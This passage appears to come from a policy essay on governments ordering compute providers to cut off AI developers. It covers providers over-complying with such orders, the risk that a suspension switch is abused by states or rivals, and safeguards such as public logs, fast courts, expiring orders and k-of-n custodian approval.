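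| Karim Khan | United States | Moved to another email service |
| Nayara Energy | European Union | Service back after about 8 days |
| Fable 5 | United States | Public access back after 19 days |

Nayara's is the clearest case of excessive compliance, in which a supplier cuts off more than the law requires. Microsoft may have worried about its European subsidiaries, which must obey EU sanctions, but it restored Nayara's service while the sanctions were still in force. The suppliers that left Amsterdam Trade Bank before the deadline may also have done more than they had to, although the licence covered only winding down. Anthropic's decision also went beyond the order, since Americans lost access, but this was mainly because it could not check nationality.

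Providers have a strong incentive to cut off more than a government order requires. A wilful violation of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, while a customer who loses service by mistake can often recover very little. The provider's liability for cutting off more than a notice covers should therefore extend to government orders. The agreement could also require the provider to apply for a licence to keep serving the customer.

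A customer has several ways to get its service back. The government can grant a licence or exempt named users, as it did for Mythos 5, or accept a remedy and lift the order. A lawsuit can help even without a judgment if, as in Nayara's case, the supplier decides not to defend the cut-off. The customer can also move to another supplier, which works for email but takes much longer when it has to replace 100,000 accelerators.

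### A switch for governments and rivals

A government could use a reliable way of cutting off dangerous AI developers to punish honest ones. The government's quarrel with Anthropic suggests this risk is more than theoretical, since the June directive came only months after a judge had found probable retaliation. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government might again turn off Anthropic's models whenever it saw fit, just as the company was preparing to sell shares. Someone familiar with the directive told Axios that it amounted to a licensing system and that companies would not dare to cross the White House.

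A competitor could also misuse the switch by reporting a minor flaw as a national emergency or, if it supplied the compute, by using a government's vague demand as an excuse to stop serving the developer. Cutting off a model can harm the people it protects. CEPA argues that the June order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

However, the directive didn't depend on any suspension agreement. The government wrote to one company, which disabled its own models. An agreement with providers would therefore add little to a government's power over a developer that obeys the law, but much more to its power over one prepared to resist an unlawful order, because the government could go straight to the provider or custodian. Chip licences would extend that power to machines in the developer's own buildings.

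Five safeguards could limit this danger:

The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited was narrow, yet he applied it to every foreigner in the world. Technical limits are harder to expand, because a credential that can only stop one named cluster can't close an account, even if an official demands it. But a government can still order the provider to use its ordinary controls.

The June letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. A public log of who ordered a cut-off, when and under which law would make secret favours and punishments harder, and it would have shown who disconnected Khan. But a log can't stop an order, and a government may classify the evidence or forbid the provider to disclose it.

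Legion didn't sue until 11 days after the June cut-off. A special court that had to hear such cases within 48 hours would speed up appeals, but it would need access to classified evidence. It would also need a change in the law, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agencies. Challengers have to rely on narrower arguments, such as a breach of the Constitution.

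If the June order had expired after 14 days, the government would have had to either justify a renewal on 26 June or let Fable 5 return five days sooner than it did. But officials can renew orders out of habit. The national emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in 1979 is still in effect because every president since has renewed it each year.

**Custodians in several countries.** If custodians in different countries must approve a suspension (threshold approval), one government can't easily order them all to do so. This is the most effective of the five against a single coercive state, but it also makes a valid suspension easier to block.

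Suppose that stopping the work requires the consent of k out of n custodians, and that one state can command m of them. The state can force a wrongful stop if m is at least k. It can block a valid stop if m is at least n − k + 1, because fewer than k custodians are then left to consent. With five custodians, the numbers are as follows.

| Consents needed to stop | Custodians a state needs to force a stop | Custodians a state needs to block one |
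| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to six, so making it harder to force a stop makes it easier to block one. If all five custodians must consent, a single government can protect a dangerous project by ordering the custodian on its territory to refuse. Requiring three consents, with each custodian in a different country, prevents any one state from forcing or blocking a stop, but three allied governments could still do either.

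A default-off licence reverses the problem, because work can continue only if the custodians consent. If four of five must approve each renewal, two refusals stop the work. A state that commands two custodians can therefore impose a wrongful suspension, but it would need to command four to prevent a valid one.

The state where the machines are can also order the data centre to ignore foreign custodians. That order would not work if the chips needed a licence from the custodians to run. But a government that relies on those chips for defence is unlikely to accept a foreign veto over them, and it could forbid developers to buy them.

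The agreement could instead exclude from the vote any custodian acting under a government's orders. But a government can forbid a custodian to reveal such an order, and a custodian that wants to avoid a difficult vote can claim to have received one.
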